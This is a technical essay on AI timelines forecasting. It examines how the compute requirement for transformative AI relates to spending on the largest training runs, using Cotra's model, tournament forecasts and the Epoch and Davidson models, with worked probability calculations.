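None of the teams' written reasons about spending that Hadshar lists starts from an estimate of the compute requirement, so the low spending forecasts weren't deduced from a high requirement. One team, for example, described a split between members who multiplied present costs by a modest factor and members who followed Cotra in expecting fast growth towards limits set by company budgets and past megaprojects. But many of the low forecasts rest on beliefs that a low requirement would undermine, as the last column of this table suggests. The judgements in that column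 are inferences, since the teams didn't discuss the question.

| Team's reason | Spending forecast it supports | Effect of learning that the requirement is low |
|---|---|---|
| The largest runs have cost about $10 million for several years | Lower | Weaker, because the next runs could be worth much more |
| Meta, Google and others are cutting costs | Lower | Little change at first, weaker later |
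| Extra training brings little profit, and recent spending was partly for show | Lower | Much weaker |
| Language models are running out of training data | Lower | Weaker, if the available data are enough |
| Cheaper chips, pre-trained models and better algorithms will offset growth in model size | Lower | Unchanged or stronger |
| Future systems will combine many small models | Lower | Unchanged or stronger |
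| Experiments longer than a few months are unwise | Lower | Unchanged |
| AI that creates more value will attract more money | Higher | Stronger |
| Rich competitors have strong incentives to develop AI | Higher | Stronger |
| Governments may launch a national or international project | Higher | Unclear |
| AI may make the economy grow explosively | Higher | Stronger, but mostly too late to matter |

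The reasons about profit would change most if compute requirements were low. One team wondered whether researchers had been showing off with large models and companies would soon cut their spending. That worry is reasonable if large models lead to nothing useful for decades, but it is very hard to maintain for someone who thinks a training run costing a few billion dollars would transform the economy.

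The argument about combining small models instead supports a positive correlation between compute requirements and spending on the largest training run. Under this argument, total spending on training would rise considerably while each experiment stayed small. Cotra had also allowed that a collection of specialised models might have a transformative effect before any single model could. If this is why the largest run requires little compute, spending on that run will be low too.

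One forecast included astronomical spending on the largest project because AI might cause explosive economic growth. Such growth would strongly link AI progress to spending, but most of the money would come after transformative AI had arrived, so it could do little to bring the arrival date forward.

The reasons in the table support forecasting higher spending if the compute requirement is low, but less strongly than if all the low spending forecasts had rested on doubts about profit. Some participants would presumably have kept their low forecasts because they expected cheaper training to make larger budgets unnecessary.

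### What Cotra's spending path already assumes

Cotra's spending path, unlike the tournament's spending question, assumes a chance to build transformative AI. Hadshar quotes at length the part of the derivation that introduces this assumption.

In the first part of Cotra's forecast, spending reaches $1 billion in 2025. In 2020, she put the most expensive published training run, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, at about $1 million, and guessed that unreleased runs had already cost $2 million to $8 million. If spending doubles every six months, it grows from that range to $1 billion in about three and a half to four and a half years. She thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that produced only promising research or modest commercial value, so this part of the forecast doesn't require anyone to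 expect a transformative model.

From 2025 onwards, Cotra asked a different question. Given the enormous incentive of training a transformative model, how much more would an AI company be willing and able to spend? Her answer went roughly like this:

1. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion.
2. Large technology companies had market values of about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. A company might borrow 10% to 50% of its value for such a project, which gives another $100 billion to $500 billion.
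3. These companies would become a larger share of the economy over the next 20 years if AI progress continued. By 2040, one of them could spend hundreds of billions on a project.
4. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost about two to ten times as much as the computation for the final run. That leaves about $100 billion for the final run in 2040.

A rise from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years, which Cotra rounded to two. The model uses 2.5 years, which gives $64 billion for 2040.

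The fourth step is uncertain because it depends on how much of a project's budget goes to its final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs were a small share of spending on research computation at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A $300 billion budget pays for a $100 billion final run if the whole project costs three times as much as the run, but only a $10 billion run if it costs 30 times as much. A company that felt sure one very large run would produce a transformative model would have good reason to move money into that run, so this ratio may depend on how close the company thinks it is to such a model.

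Cotra based the spending ceiling on public megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's American GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that Cotra expected AI to be more valuable than either, both economically and strategically, and allowed up to 1% of GDP a year for up to five years, or up to 5% of a year's GDP in total. If the final run takes a fifth of that total, it can cost 1% of GDP. Lennart Heim, who led work on compute governance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Fortune (2024) that the capabilities "need to be quite good" for a run on this scale.

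In her interview with Filan, Cotra said her spending figures assume that people believe they have a good shot at some extraordinary AI system, not that they know they will get one. She admitted that her report was a little ambiguous about this. Some critics had called the eventual trillion-dollar runs far too expensive, while others had said it would be rational to pay much more for transformative AI.

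Cotra's spending path is therefore conditional on what investors believe, and the compute requirement affects how likely that condition is to hold. If the requirement were 10^28 FLOP, investors could easily believe by 2030 that they had a good chance of success. If it were 10^41, they probably wouldn't believe so even in 2040, when they pay $64 billion for a run in the model. They could still be mistaken, and pay for enormous runs when success required far more compute than they could buy.

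The right correction depends on which spending path a modeller uses. Cotra's path already includes the incentive to spend more when requirements are low, so a modeller should keep it unchanged for low requirements and lower it for high ones. A modeller using the tournament's path, which doesn't assume the incentive, should raise spending for low requirements. Both corrections produce a negative correlation between requirements and spending, but applying the wrong one will count the incentive twice or leave it out.

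### Accepting an estimate and supposing it

The 2023 comment was about what the tournament's forecasters would predict if they *agreed* that the compute requirement was low. Whatever persuaded them could also affect their spending forecast directly. But supposing a low requirement for the sake of argument adds no evidence, so the spending forecast should change only as far as the supposition itself implies.

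In the invented joint forecast used earlier, fast spending has a 50% chance overall, an 80% chance if the compute requirement is low, and a 20% chance if it is high. A forecaster who supposes that the requirement is low immediately raises the chance of fast spending from 50% to 80%.

A forecaster who accepts some evidence E for a low requirement has to average over what remains possible:

P(fast | E) = P(low | E) × P(fast | low, E) + P(high | E) × P(fast | high, E)

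If evidence raises the probability of a low compute requirement from, say, 50% to 70%, its effect on the spending forecast depends on what the evidence is.

| Evidence | Fast spending if low | Fast spending if high | Fast spending overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate of the brain's computation that only specialists read | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| A new AI product that sells extremely well | 90% | 50% | 78% |
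| A method that trains the same models for much less | 60% | 10% | 45% |

For the first forecaster, the estimate of the brain's computation affects spending only through the compute requirement, so the chance of fast spending rises from 50% part of the way towards 80%. For the second, strong sales would raise investment even if the requirement turned out to be high. The third expects developers to save money with the cheaper method, so the chance of fast spending falls below 50% even though a low requirement has become more likely. All three would report the same distribution of compute requirements, so someone who knew only that distribution couldn't tell which spending forecast should go with it.

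Anyone who asks for conditional forecasts should therefore specify what else to assume. The question "How much will the largest run cost in 2030 if 10^28 FLOP is enough, whether or not anyone knows it?" accounts for effects on revenue but doesn't specify what investors believe. The question "How much will it cost if most AI researchers become convinced by 2028 that 10^28 FLOP is enough?" also assumes public knowledge of the requirement, so the answer should be higher. A timelines model normally needs the answer to the first question, because each of its cases assumes a particular true requirement without assuming that anyone knows it.

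### Which direction to assume

A negative correlation between compute requirements and spending is the better assumption when developers can sell the systems they build on the way to transformative AI, investors can see evidence that the requirement is low, and the supply of chips and power can still grow. It is also a natural way to correct a spending forecast like the tournament's, which partly reflects doubts about whether larger models will be worth the money.

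A positive correlation between compute requirements and spending makes more sense if methods that use little compute, or many small models, are enough, because developers would then have little use for a larger run. It could also arise if governments learned that the requirement was somewhat more than private companies could afford and decided to pay the difference. Both are possible, but each depends on fairly specific circumstances, whereas the revenue argument requires only paying customers. Treating requirements and spending as independent is a fair approximation when supply limits constrain spending at every requirement in the model, or when the case for a low requirement is an abstract argument that investors haven't heard and products haven't yet confirmed.

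The time horizon matters at least as much. Companies have mostly set their budgets and ordered their chips for the next year or two. Present spending also reflects whatever investors have noticed so far, so someone who adopts a lower requirement has little reason to change their forecast of spending over that period. The level of spending still matters a great deal for early dates. Cotra told Filan that starting at $100 billion instead of $1 billion would raise her model's probability for the next five years from 3% to 10%. But a modeller should estimate that level from current data rather than from a belief about the requirement.

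The negative link between compute requirements and spending should be strongest from about three to fifteen years ahead, because that leaves time for products to earn money, investors to respond, and suppliers to build factories and power stations. The link mostly changes how fast spending grows, and its effect on forecast dates can be modest. In Cotra's model, shortening the doubling time of spending from 2.5 years to one year raises the probability of transformative AI by 2036 only from 20% to 25%.

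Later on, the ceiling of 1% of GDP limits spending. Spending reaches that ceiling in about 2050 with Cotra's doubling time, in about 2035 if spending doubles every year, and not until 2070 if it doubles every three years. After that, a lower compute requirement can't raise spending further unless it also raises the ceiling.

By 2060, low compute requirements mostly no longer affect the forecast, because developers would already have met them. Spending in 2060 matters only if decades of larger and larger runs haven't produced transformative AI. Investors might still be making good money from lesser systems, or a government might have taken over the effort. But they would also have seen many expensive runs fall short, so a forecaster who expects investors or a government to keep spending 1% of GDP on the next run needs a reason other than Cotra's original one, the hope of transformative AI.

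## Calculating how much the link changes a forecast

Linking the compute requirement to spending can double the chance of an early date without changing the median. The size of the effect depends on the year and on how uncertain each input is. The smallest example that shows this has two possible values for each input.

### Two requirements and two growth rates

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^26 FLOP, and a forecaster thinks transformative AI is equally likely to need 10^30 or 10^36 FLOP. Better chips and algorithms together add 0.22 orders of magnitude a year to effective compute. Growth in spending is equally likely to add another 0.12 (Cotra's rate) or 0.04 (close to the superforecasters' rate). The gap is 4 or 10 orders of magnitude, and dividing it by the total growth rate gives the number of years needed to close it, so there are four possible dates.

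| Requirement | Fast spending growth | Slow spending growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 4 ÷ 0.34 = 11.8 years | 4 ÷ 0.26 = 15.4 years |
| 10^36 FLOP | 10 ÷ 0.34 = 29.4 years | 10 ÷ 0.26 = 38.5 years |

If the inputs are unrelated, each date has a 25% chance. If a low requirement always comes with fast spending, only the earliest and latest dates, 11.8 and 38.5, remain possible, with a 50% chance each. If a low requirement always comes with slow spending, only the two middle dates remain possible.

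| Joint forecast | Chance within 12 years | Chance within 30 years | Average date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated inputs | 25% | 75% | 23.8 years |
| Low requirement always with fast spending | 50% | 50% | 25.1 years |
| Low requirement always with slow spending | 0% | 100% | 22.4 years |

The average arrival dates differ by less than three years, but the probability of arrival within 12 years ranges from zero to 50%. A negative correlation moves probability from the middle dates to the earliest and latest ones. It therefore makes arrival within 12 years more likely and arrival within 30 years less likely, rather than simply shortening timelines.

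Weaker links give results in between. If q is the probability of a low requirement together with fast spending, then a high requirement with slow spending also has probability q, because each input's two values are equally likely. The chance is therefore q within 12 years and 1 − q within 30. In the invented joint forecast used earlier, q is 40%, so the two chances are 40% and 60%.

Someone who assumes that the requirement is 10^30 can ignore the lower row of dates. The chance that the date falls within 12 years is then the chance of fast spending given a low requirement, which is 50% if the inputs are unrelated, 80% in the intermediate case and 100% at the extreme. But fast spending brings the date forward by only 3.6 years, while the difference between the two requirements changes it by about 18 to 23 years.

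### The limits that separate forecasts set

No joint forecast could push the 12-year figure above 50%, because the low requirement has only a 50% chance to begin with. In general, if event A has probability a and event B has probability b, then

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower bound holds because events whose probabilities add to more than 100% must overlap. In the example, a and b are both 50%, so q lies between 0% and 50%. The last two rows of the table are therefore the most extreme results the separate forecasts allow. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) states the same inequality for whole distributions, where a and b are the chances that each variable falls at or below a chosen value.

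A modeller can calculate these bounds before estimating the correlation, and sometimes the bounds are narrow enough that no estimate is needed. Suppose a forecaster gives a low requirement a 5% chance and fast spending a 50% chance. The probability of both is 2.5% if they are unrelated and at most 5% however they are linked. But if the chances are 70% for a low requirement and 60% for fast spending, the probability of both is between 30% and 60%, a range wide enough to be worth narrowing.

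### The same calculation with continuous distributions

Real forecasts allow many values for each input. It is convenient to write r for the logarithm (to base ten) of the compute requirement and s for the logarithm of spending in a given year, so that one unit of either is an order of magnitude. If both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σr and σs and a correlation of ρ, then the gap between the requirement and effective compute is also normal (strictly, this needs the two to be jointly normal). Leaving aside uncertainty about chips and algorithms, its variance is

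σr² + σs² − 2ρσrσs

The last term has a minus sign because spending narrows the gap. When ρ is negative, the gap varies more because low requirements tend to come with high spending, which narrows the gap further, and high requirements tend to come with low spending, which leaves it wider.

If σr = 3, σs = 1 and the average gap in a given year is 4 orders of magnitude, then with ρ = 0 the gap's variance is 10 and its standard deviation is about 3.2. The gap has closed by that year if it is at least 4 orders of magnitude, or about 1.26 standard deviations, below its average, which has a 10% chance.

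| ρ | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the gap has closed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.0 | 16% |
| −0.5 | 3.6 | 13% |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10% |
| +0.5 | 2.6 | 7% |
| +1 | 2.0 | 2% |

The Fréchet bounds on the chance that developers can meet the requirement are about 1% and 27%. These are wider than the 2% and 16% that perfect correlations give, although in the first example perfect correlations did give the limits. The upper bound can be derived by considering a level 1.67 orders of magnitude above the effective compute expected that year. If developers can meet the requirement, then either the requirement is below that level or the supply is above it, since otherwise the supply would fall short. The first has a 22% chance and the second a 5% chance, so the chance that developers can meet the requirement is at most 27%. Any other level also gives a valid upper limit, but a looser one.

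Reaching 27% takes an unusual pattern in which spending is fairly high for the lowest requirements, highest for requirements that are only just within reach, and lower for the rest. Government funding for moderately high requirements could produce a similar pattern, but probably not one close enough to get near 27%.

### Updating spending for a different requirement

So far the link has changed a joint forecast whose separate parts stayed fixed. The 2023 commenters had a different operation in mind, in which somebody adopts a lower requirement and then asks what spending to expect. For normal distributions with averages μr and μs, the answer is

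E[s|r] = μs + ρ(σs/σr)(r − μr)

where E[s|r] is the expected value of s given r. With the numbers above and ρ = −0.5, the multiplier on the last bracket is −1/6. A requirement 6 orders of magnitude lower therefore raises s by 1, which is a tenfold increase in expected spending. Some uncertainty about spending remains, with a standard deviation of σs√(1 − ρ²), or 0.87 instead of 1.

Consider a requirement 3 orders of magnitude below the average, which leaves a gap of 1 before any change to spending.

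| ρ | Change in expected spending | Chance that the gap has closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 16% |
| −0.5 | About three times higher | 28% |
| +0.5 | About three times lower | 4% |

The 4% is below the 7% that a positive correlation of the same size gave earlier, even though the requirement is now lower, because the 7% included some chance of even lower requirements and assuming an exact value removes that chance.

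Changing ρ from 0 to −0.5 raises the probability from 16% to 28% here, compared with 10% to 13% in the joint forecast. The effect on a central date is smaller. At the growth rates in Cotra's model, a requirement 3 orders of magnitude lower brings the date forward by 8.3 years if spending stays the same, and by 9.7 years with the extra half an order of magnitude of spending. In general, the link increases the effect of a lower requirement by a fraction −ρσs/σr, which is small when future spending is much less uncertain than the requirement.

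The formula assumes an exact value for the requirement. If evidence instead lowers a forecaster's average estimate of r by 3, the forecaster can apply the same multiplier to that change, provided the evidence affects spending only through the requirement. The multiplier gives too small a change for evidence such as a hugely successful product, which would raise investment even if the requirement stayed the same.

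#### Choosing a value for ρ

Few people have intuitions about correlation coefficients, so it helps to calculate ρ from their answers to easier questions. Suppose a forecaster expects the largest run of 2040 to cost $30 billion if the requirement is 10^28 FLOP and $3 billion if it is 10^35. Spending falls by 1 order of magnitude as the requirement rises by 7, so the slope is −1/7. Multiplying by σr/σs, which is 3, gives a ρ of about −0.43. If the second answer were $30 million, ρ would be about −1.29, which is impossible because a correlation can't be below −1. The forecaster would then have to widen the overall spending forecast or bring the two answers closer together.

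Forecasters can also check their value of ρ by using the formula in reverse, to estimate the requirement from spending. If ρ is −0.5, learning that spending in 2040 was ten times higher than expected should change the estimate of the requirement by ρ(σr/σs), or −1.5 orders of magnitude, which lowers it by a factor of about 30. Many forecasters would find that far too large a change to infer from spending. A forecaster who would lower the requirement by only a factor of four is using a ρ of about −0.2. With that ρ, a requirement 6 orders of magnitude lower raises expected spending by a factor of 2.5 instead of ten.

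#### The superforecasters' spending forecast

The tournament's numbers allow a rough attempt at the correction the 2023 commenter had in mind. For Cotra's model to match the superforecasters' direct answer, they would need to be 96% sure that the requirement is above 10^33 FLOP. If they were, a σr of 3 puts their central estimate near 10^38 FLOP. Someone who uses their spending forecasts but puts the requirement at 10^30 FLOP is a little over 8 orders of magnitude below them.

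The superforecasters' median of $100 million and 95th percentile of $250 million for 2030 imply a σ of only about 0.24. With ρ = −0.5, the formula raises the median to about $215 million. Even a perfect negative correlation raises it only to about $460 million.

So either the correction is small or the formula is the wrong way to calculate it, and the second seems quite possible. On these assumptions, a requirement of 10^30 or less has about a 1 in 300 chance. The superforecasters could have expected enormous spending in that case without visibly changing their 95th percentile. We can infer almost nothing from their separate forecasts about the spending they would have predicted in that case, and the formula's straight line is a guess there.

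### When the link matters

The table below compares a correlation of −0.5 with none for several combinations of uncertainty.

| Case | σr | σs | Average gap | Chance at ρ = 0 | Chance at ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement far more uncertain than spending | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 21% | 22% |
| Main example | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10% | 13% |
| Equal uncertainty | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 3% | 6% |
| Gap closed on average | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
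| Effective compute well above the average requirement | 3 | 1 | −4 | 90% | 87% |

In the first row, uncertainty about the requirement far outweighs everything else. Cotra's distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude and is closest to this row, so adding a moderate link to her overall forecast should make little difference. A forecast that narrows the requirement to a few orders of magnitude is closer to the third row, where the same correlation doubles the chance of an early date.

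The link has no effect in the fourth row, where the average gap is zero. A normal distribution is symmetric, so the chance is then 50% however widely the gap varies. The median date in this simple version therefore doesn't depend on ρ, but two models with the same median can still give considerably different probabilities for the next ten years. After the median date the effect reverses, as in the last row, because a negative correlation makes a high requirement more likely to coincide with low spending.

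A forecaster who lowers the compute requirement but keeps someone else's spending forecast will still get the wrong median, because the averages themselves are wrong and the median moves with them.

### Drawing correlated samples

Most timelines models are simulations, in which a computer picks a value for each input, calculates a date and repeats this thousands of times. Adding a correlation takes one extra line:

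1. Draw two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Set r = μr + σr z₁.
3. Set s = μs + σs(ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂).
4. Calculate the gap or the date from r and s, and repeat.

Both inputs now depend on z₁, which creates the correlation. The square root keeps the standard deviation of s at σs, so the spending forecast on its own doesn't change. Suppose the computer draws z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0.6 in the main example. The requirement is then 3 orders of magnitude below average. With ρ = 0, spending is 0.6 above average and a gap of 0.4 remains. With ρ = −0.5, spending is 1.02 above average and the gap has just closed.

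Cotra's distribution of compute requirements is a mixture of six anchors and isn't normal, but a modeller can still draw z₁ and z₂ as above, find the percentile of each, and take the value at that percentile in the corresponding forecast. If samples of both inputs already exist, the Iman–Conover method reorders one list until its ranks have the desired correlation with the other's. Both methods leave the separate forecasts unchanged. If the link isn't a straight line, as when moderately high requirements attract government money, drawing the requirement first and then spending from a forecast conditional on it is better.

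The modeller should draw one spending path for each simulated future and use that path throughout. Drawing a new level of spending every year gives each future many chances at a year of unusually high spending, which makes the forecast dates too early.

Some published timelines models draw correlated samples for inputs other than compute requirements and spending. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company will have a system that can do any coding task its best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of their model adds up the time needed to overcome several remaining difficulties, and draws those times with a positive correlation because the difficulties are probably related. Lifland gave a 10% chance that learning to handle complex codebases would take more than 18 months at the 2024 pace of progress, and a 10% chance that learning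 to work without outside feedback would take more than 45 months. Both delays would occur together 1% of the time if they were independent, and 10% of the time if they were as strongly correlated as possible. A positive correlation widens the range of dates in this model because the model adds the two times. It would narrow the range in a compute-based model, which subtracts spending from the requirement.

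The US Environmental Protection Agency expects risk analysts to discuss whether their inputs are moderately to strongly correlated, account for any such correlations, and describe how they affect the result. A timelines modeller could do much the same by publishing the probabilities for a correlation of ρ = 0 and for one or two other plausible values.

### Inputs that are single numbers

Cotra's published model is hard to use for these calculations because it has no distribution of spending to draw from. Matthew Barnett criticised this in 2022. Cotra had given the compute requirement a very wide distribution but used single guesses for spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, so the final probabilities did not include her uncertainty about them. Barnett thought that including it would make the result considerably wider. Marius Hobbhahn, who put different inputs into the model and got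 a median of 2036, similarly thought that the rates of progress in chips and algorithms should ideally be distributions that change over time. To compensate, Hobbhahn widened a personal forecast by judgement afterwards.

Barnett also expected slower progress in chips than Cotra did, and concluded from the two criticisms together that the forecast should be later and less certain. One commenter replied that the extra uncertainty should also raise the probability of AGI by 2030, since it makes both early and late dates more likely.

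The reply is right if the inputs are unrelated, but the effect may be small. In the main example, fixing spending at its average gives a 9% chance that the gap has closed. Giving spending a standard deviation of 1 raises the chance to 10%, and a correlation of −0.5 between spending and the requirement raises it further to 13%. With a correlation of +0.5, the chance is 7%, lower than when spending is fixed. The chance is lower whenever ρ is greater than σs/(2σr), or 1/6 here, because spending then tends to rise with the requirement and offsets part of its variation.

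An input fixed at one value can't depend on another input. Learning the requirement can't change a spending forecast with only one possible value, and the term containing ρ in the variance formula is zero when σs is zero. In the first example, fixing spending growth at its average of 0.08 leaves two possible dates, 13.3 and 33.3 years away. The chance is then 0% within 12 years and 50% within 30, and a link between the inputs can't change either figure.

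Karnofsky answered Barnett in Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, partly by pointing to a conservative version of Cotra's model. It assumes slower chip progress, a much lower limit on chips' eventual efficiency and several other unfavourable inputs, but still gives a 50% chance by 2100. Karnofsky also thought it was a mistake to make the hardware forecast less favourable without changing the other inputs, because developers would put more effort into software if chips improved slowly. Barnett agreed that the other inputs should change, but doubted that algorithms would improve faster, since researchers would also have less computation for testing new ideas.

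Karnofsky and Barnett disagreed about whether another correlation, the one between the contributions of chips and algorithms, is negative (Karnofsky) or positive (Barnett). This correlation affects the width of the forecast in the same way. If the contributions by some year are uncertain, each with a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, their combined contribution has a standard deviation of 1.0 with a correlation of −0.5, 1.4 with no correlation, and 1.7 with a correlation of +0.5.

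#### A spending path for each anchor

A modeller can add most of the link between requirements and spending to Cotra's model without building a full simulation. Her model already gives each anchor its own rate of algorithmic progress, and it could also give each one its own spending path. In the main example, replacing the spending distribution with the expected spending for each requirement gives a 12.7% chance that the gap has closed, compared with 13.4% for the full calculation.

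With the slope of −1/6 used above, and the middle neural network anchor as the reference point, the adjustments to spending are as follows.

| Anchor | Central requirement, FLOP | Multiply spending by |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 12 |
| Short-horizon neural network | 10^32 | 2.6 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 1.8 |
| Medium-horizon neural network | 3 × 10^34 | 1 |
| Long-horizon neural network | 10^37 | 0.4 |
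| Evolution | 10^41 | 0.08 |

These multipliers apply to a spending path that does not depend on the compute requirement. Cotra's path already includes the incentive to build a transformative model, so a modeller who uses it should divide the whole column by 12.

The multipliers also need time to take effect. If each one starts at 1 and grows steadily over 15 years, the short-horizon anchor's date moves from 15 years after the start to about 14. The lifetime anchor has the largest multiplier on the list, but at Cotra's rates developers reach 10^28 FLOP in about four years without it, so the extra spending moves that date only about eight months earlier.

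## Models in which spending responds to AI progress

A modeller who adds a correlation ρ between the compute requirement and spending has to choose its size, mostly by judgement. Alternatively, the model can calculate spending from AI progress and the returns that investors expect. Economists would call spending endogenous in such a model, and exogenous if the modeller supplied it from outside. With endogenous spending, a low compute requirement can raise spending without anyone choosing a value for ρ. But the modeller still has to decide what the investors know, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

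### Separate draws in the Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, into which Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts, is a useful baseline because its spending doesn't respond to AI progress at all. For each simulated future, the computer draws a compute requirement T, a growth rate g for spending, a growth rate w for world output, and the largest share p of world output that one training run can cost. It also draws a growth rate a (in orders of magnitude per year) and an upper limit M for algorithmic gains. Epoch AI gives each of these its own distribution, and no draw affects another. The computer then works through the years:

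- Trend spending: S(t + 1) = (1 + g) × S(t)
- World output: P(t + 1) = (1 + w) × P(t)
- Actual spending: I(t + 1) = κ(S(t), p × P(t))
- Algorithmic gain: A(t) = κ(10^(a(t − 2022)), M)

The function κ(v, L) = L × (1 − e^(−v/L)) keeps a growing quantity v below a limit L. It hardly changes v while v is small, and it gives 63% of the limit when v equals L. If F(t) is the number of FLOP per dollar, transformative AI arrives in the first year in which

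A(t) × I(t) × F(t) > T

Epoch AI also includes a small link between chip progress and chip lifetime. It assumes that owners replace a chip after 1.2 ÷ (0.1 + r) years, where r is the yearly growth in chip speed. A chip lasts three years at 30% growth and would last twelve if growth stopped. The longer lifetime partly offsets slower chip progress, because each chip does more work before its owner replaces it.

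In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for annual spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246%, or 0.39 to 0.54 orders of magnitude a year. Hadshar's comparison used the older range. The appendix that contains the model's equations also still lists the older range, along with an even older rate of algorithmic progress, so the figures below combine the appendix's equations with the revised ranges. With these ranges, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The median is 2029, compared with 2036 in Hadshar's runs.

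The revision also changed which spending input matters most. The 80% range for the ceiling p is 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023, with a median near $165 billion. Starting from $61 million, trend spending now passes that median in about seven years, compared with about sixteen under the older range. The ceiling therefore determines most of the spending in the model after 2030 or so, and a modeller linking spending to the requirement should probably correlate T with p as well as with g.

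In the published model, a high spending ceiling is no more likely if transformative AI needs 10^27 FLOP than if it needs 10^33. Epoch AI did shift the distribution of T upwards because training runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. The model therefore uses past spending to estimate the requirement, as Cotra's report does, but does not use the requirement to forecast future spending.

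### Davidson's wake-up point

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy rebuilt Cotra's model so that spending, chips and algorithms all respond to AI progress. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, described the main steps:

1. The modeller chooses a compute requirement for AGI, here meaning AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson's median is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.
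2. A lower requirement applies to AI that could readily perform 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value. Davidson's best guess is that this takes 10,000 times less effective compute. The model interpolates between the two.
3. As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks, including tasks in chip design and AI research, so hardware and algorithms improve faster.
4. At a "wake-up" point, people with money notice how valuable AI has become. Spending on training runs and on both kinds of research then grows faster than before.
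5. The extra spending brings the remaining tasks within reach sooner.

Davidson expected spending to rise because AI that could perform 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, far more than the world was spending on hardware research (about $100 billion a year) and AI software research (about $20 billion).

Investors in this model respond to what AI can already do, so they don't need to know the requirement. The requirement still affects spending because it determines when AI becomes useful enough for them to respond. The 20% mark is at 10^32 FLOP if AGI needs 10^36, and at 10^27 if AGI needs 10^31. Developers would reach the lower mark about 14 years earlier at the growth rates in Cotra's model. In any year between those two dates, spending will normally be higher if the requirement is low. The model therefore produces a negative correlation between the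 requirement and spending, of the kind that other modellers have to specify directly.

When the simulation samples its inputs from Davidson's beliefs, the median wake-up year is about 2037 and the median year for AGI is about 2043, so extra spending has roughly six years to take effect. In a tenth of the simulations, wake-up happens before about 2027, and in a tenth, AGI arrives before about 2029. If these are mostly the same simulations, higher spending has only two or three years to make a difference in them. Within a year, higher spending could do little except give one developer a larger share of existing chips. Davidson also expected new researchers and new chip factories to take years to contribute much.

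The gap between 20% and 100% may itself depend on the requirement. Davidson thought a wide gap was most plausible if AGI is very hard to build. When the median requirement is lowered from 10^36 to 10^31, Davidson's probability that AI goes from 20% to 100% in under three years rises from about 50% to about 70%. If the requirement is low, then, investors would take notice sooner but have less time to act. A model that keeps the gap at four orders of magnitude whatever the requirement will probably overstate how much the boom in spending moves the earliest dates.

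AI progress feeds back on itself through AI's contribution to research as well as through spending. In the simulations, the research contribution shortens the period from 20% to 100% by a factor of about 2.5. If that happens, early dates depend less on investors than in Cotra's model.

### Investment chosen for its return in GATE

Investors in Davidson's model wait for evidence. Epoch AI (2025), in *GATE*, instead calculated how much the world should invest if it could see the benefits coming. The model uses a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole world's output. At each moment the planner divides output between consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and other capital, and tries to make this total as large as possible:

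∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, n is population growth, and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. A higher η means that extra consumption is worth less to people who already consume a lot. The planner gives up some consumption now and gets more later, because larger training runs automate more work. Once automation begins to rise above its initial share f₀, the share of tasks that AI can perform is

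f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + Δ) ÷ Δ

where C is the effective compute of the largest training run, with an allowance for letting models compute for longer when they are used. T is the amount needed for full automation, and Δ is the number of orders of magnitude between the start of the rise and T. If Δ is 4 and f₀ is close to zero, each extra order of magnitude automates another quarter of all tasks.

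Lowering T makes a dollar invested today more valuable, because full automation is closer. The planner therefore spends more right away, before there are any new AI products to sell. Requirements affect spending more strongly here than in Davidson's model, where they have no effect until AI is useful enough to cause a wake-up.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that the optimal investment in AI for 2025 in GATE was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* said investment in computing alone might exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times the level at the time. The argument for such large investments is that the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, so a planner who can bring full automation forward should be willing to spend a great deal to do so.

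Epoch AI included two optional corrections that lower investment. The first makes the planner undervalue research, since a company usually captures only part of the benefit from its discoveries. Making the planner undervalue research by a factor of ten hardly changed investment in the first year. The second makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. With both corrections on, and a 50% chance that AI never gets beyond 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can do all of them, initial investment fell to about 15% of world output, which is still about $16 trillion.

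In that second correction, the possible automation curves are identical until one levels off. Once automation passes 30%, the planner rules out the curve that levels off there, and the probability of full automation jumps from 50% to 100%. If Δ is 4 and f₀ is negligible, this happens 2.8 orders of magnitude below T. The jump is rather like Davidson's wake-up point, although the planner was already investing heavily before it.

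But only one of the curves reaches full automation, so the planner may doubt that full automation is possible but still knows exactly how much computation it would take. This version of the model doesn't represent an investor who is unsure whether the requirement is 10^30 or 10^36 FLOP, so GATE is best read as an upper limit on how strongly spending could respond.

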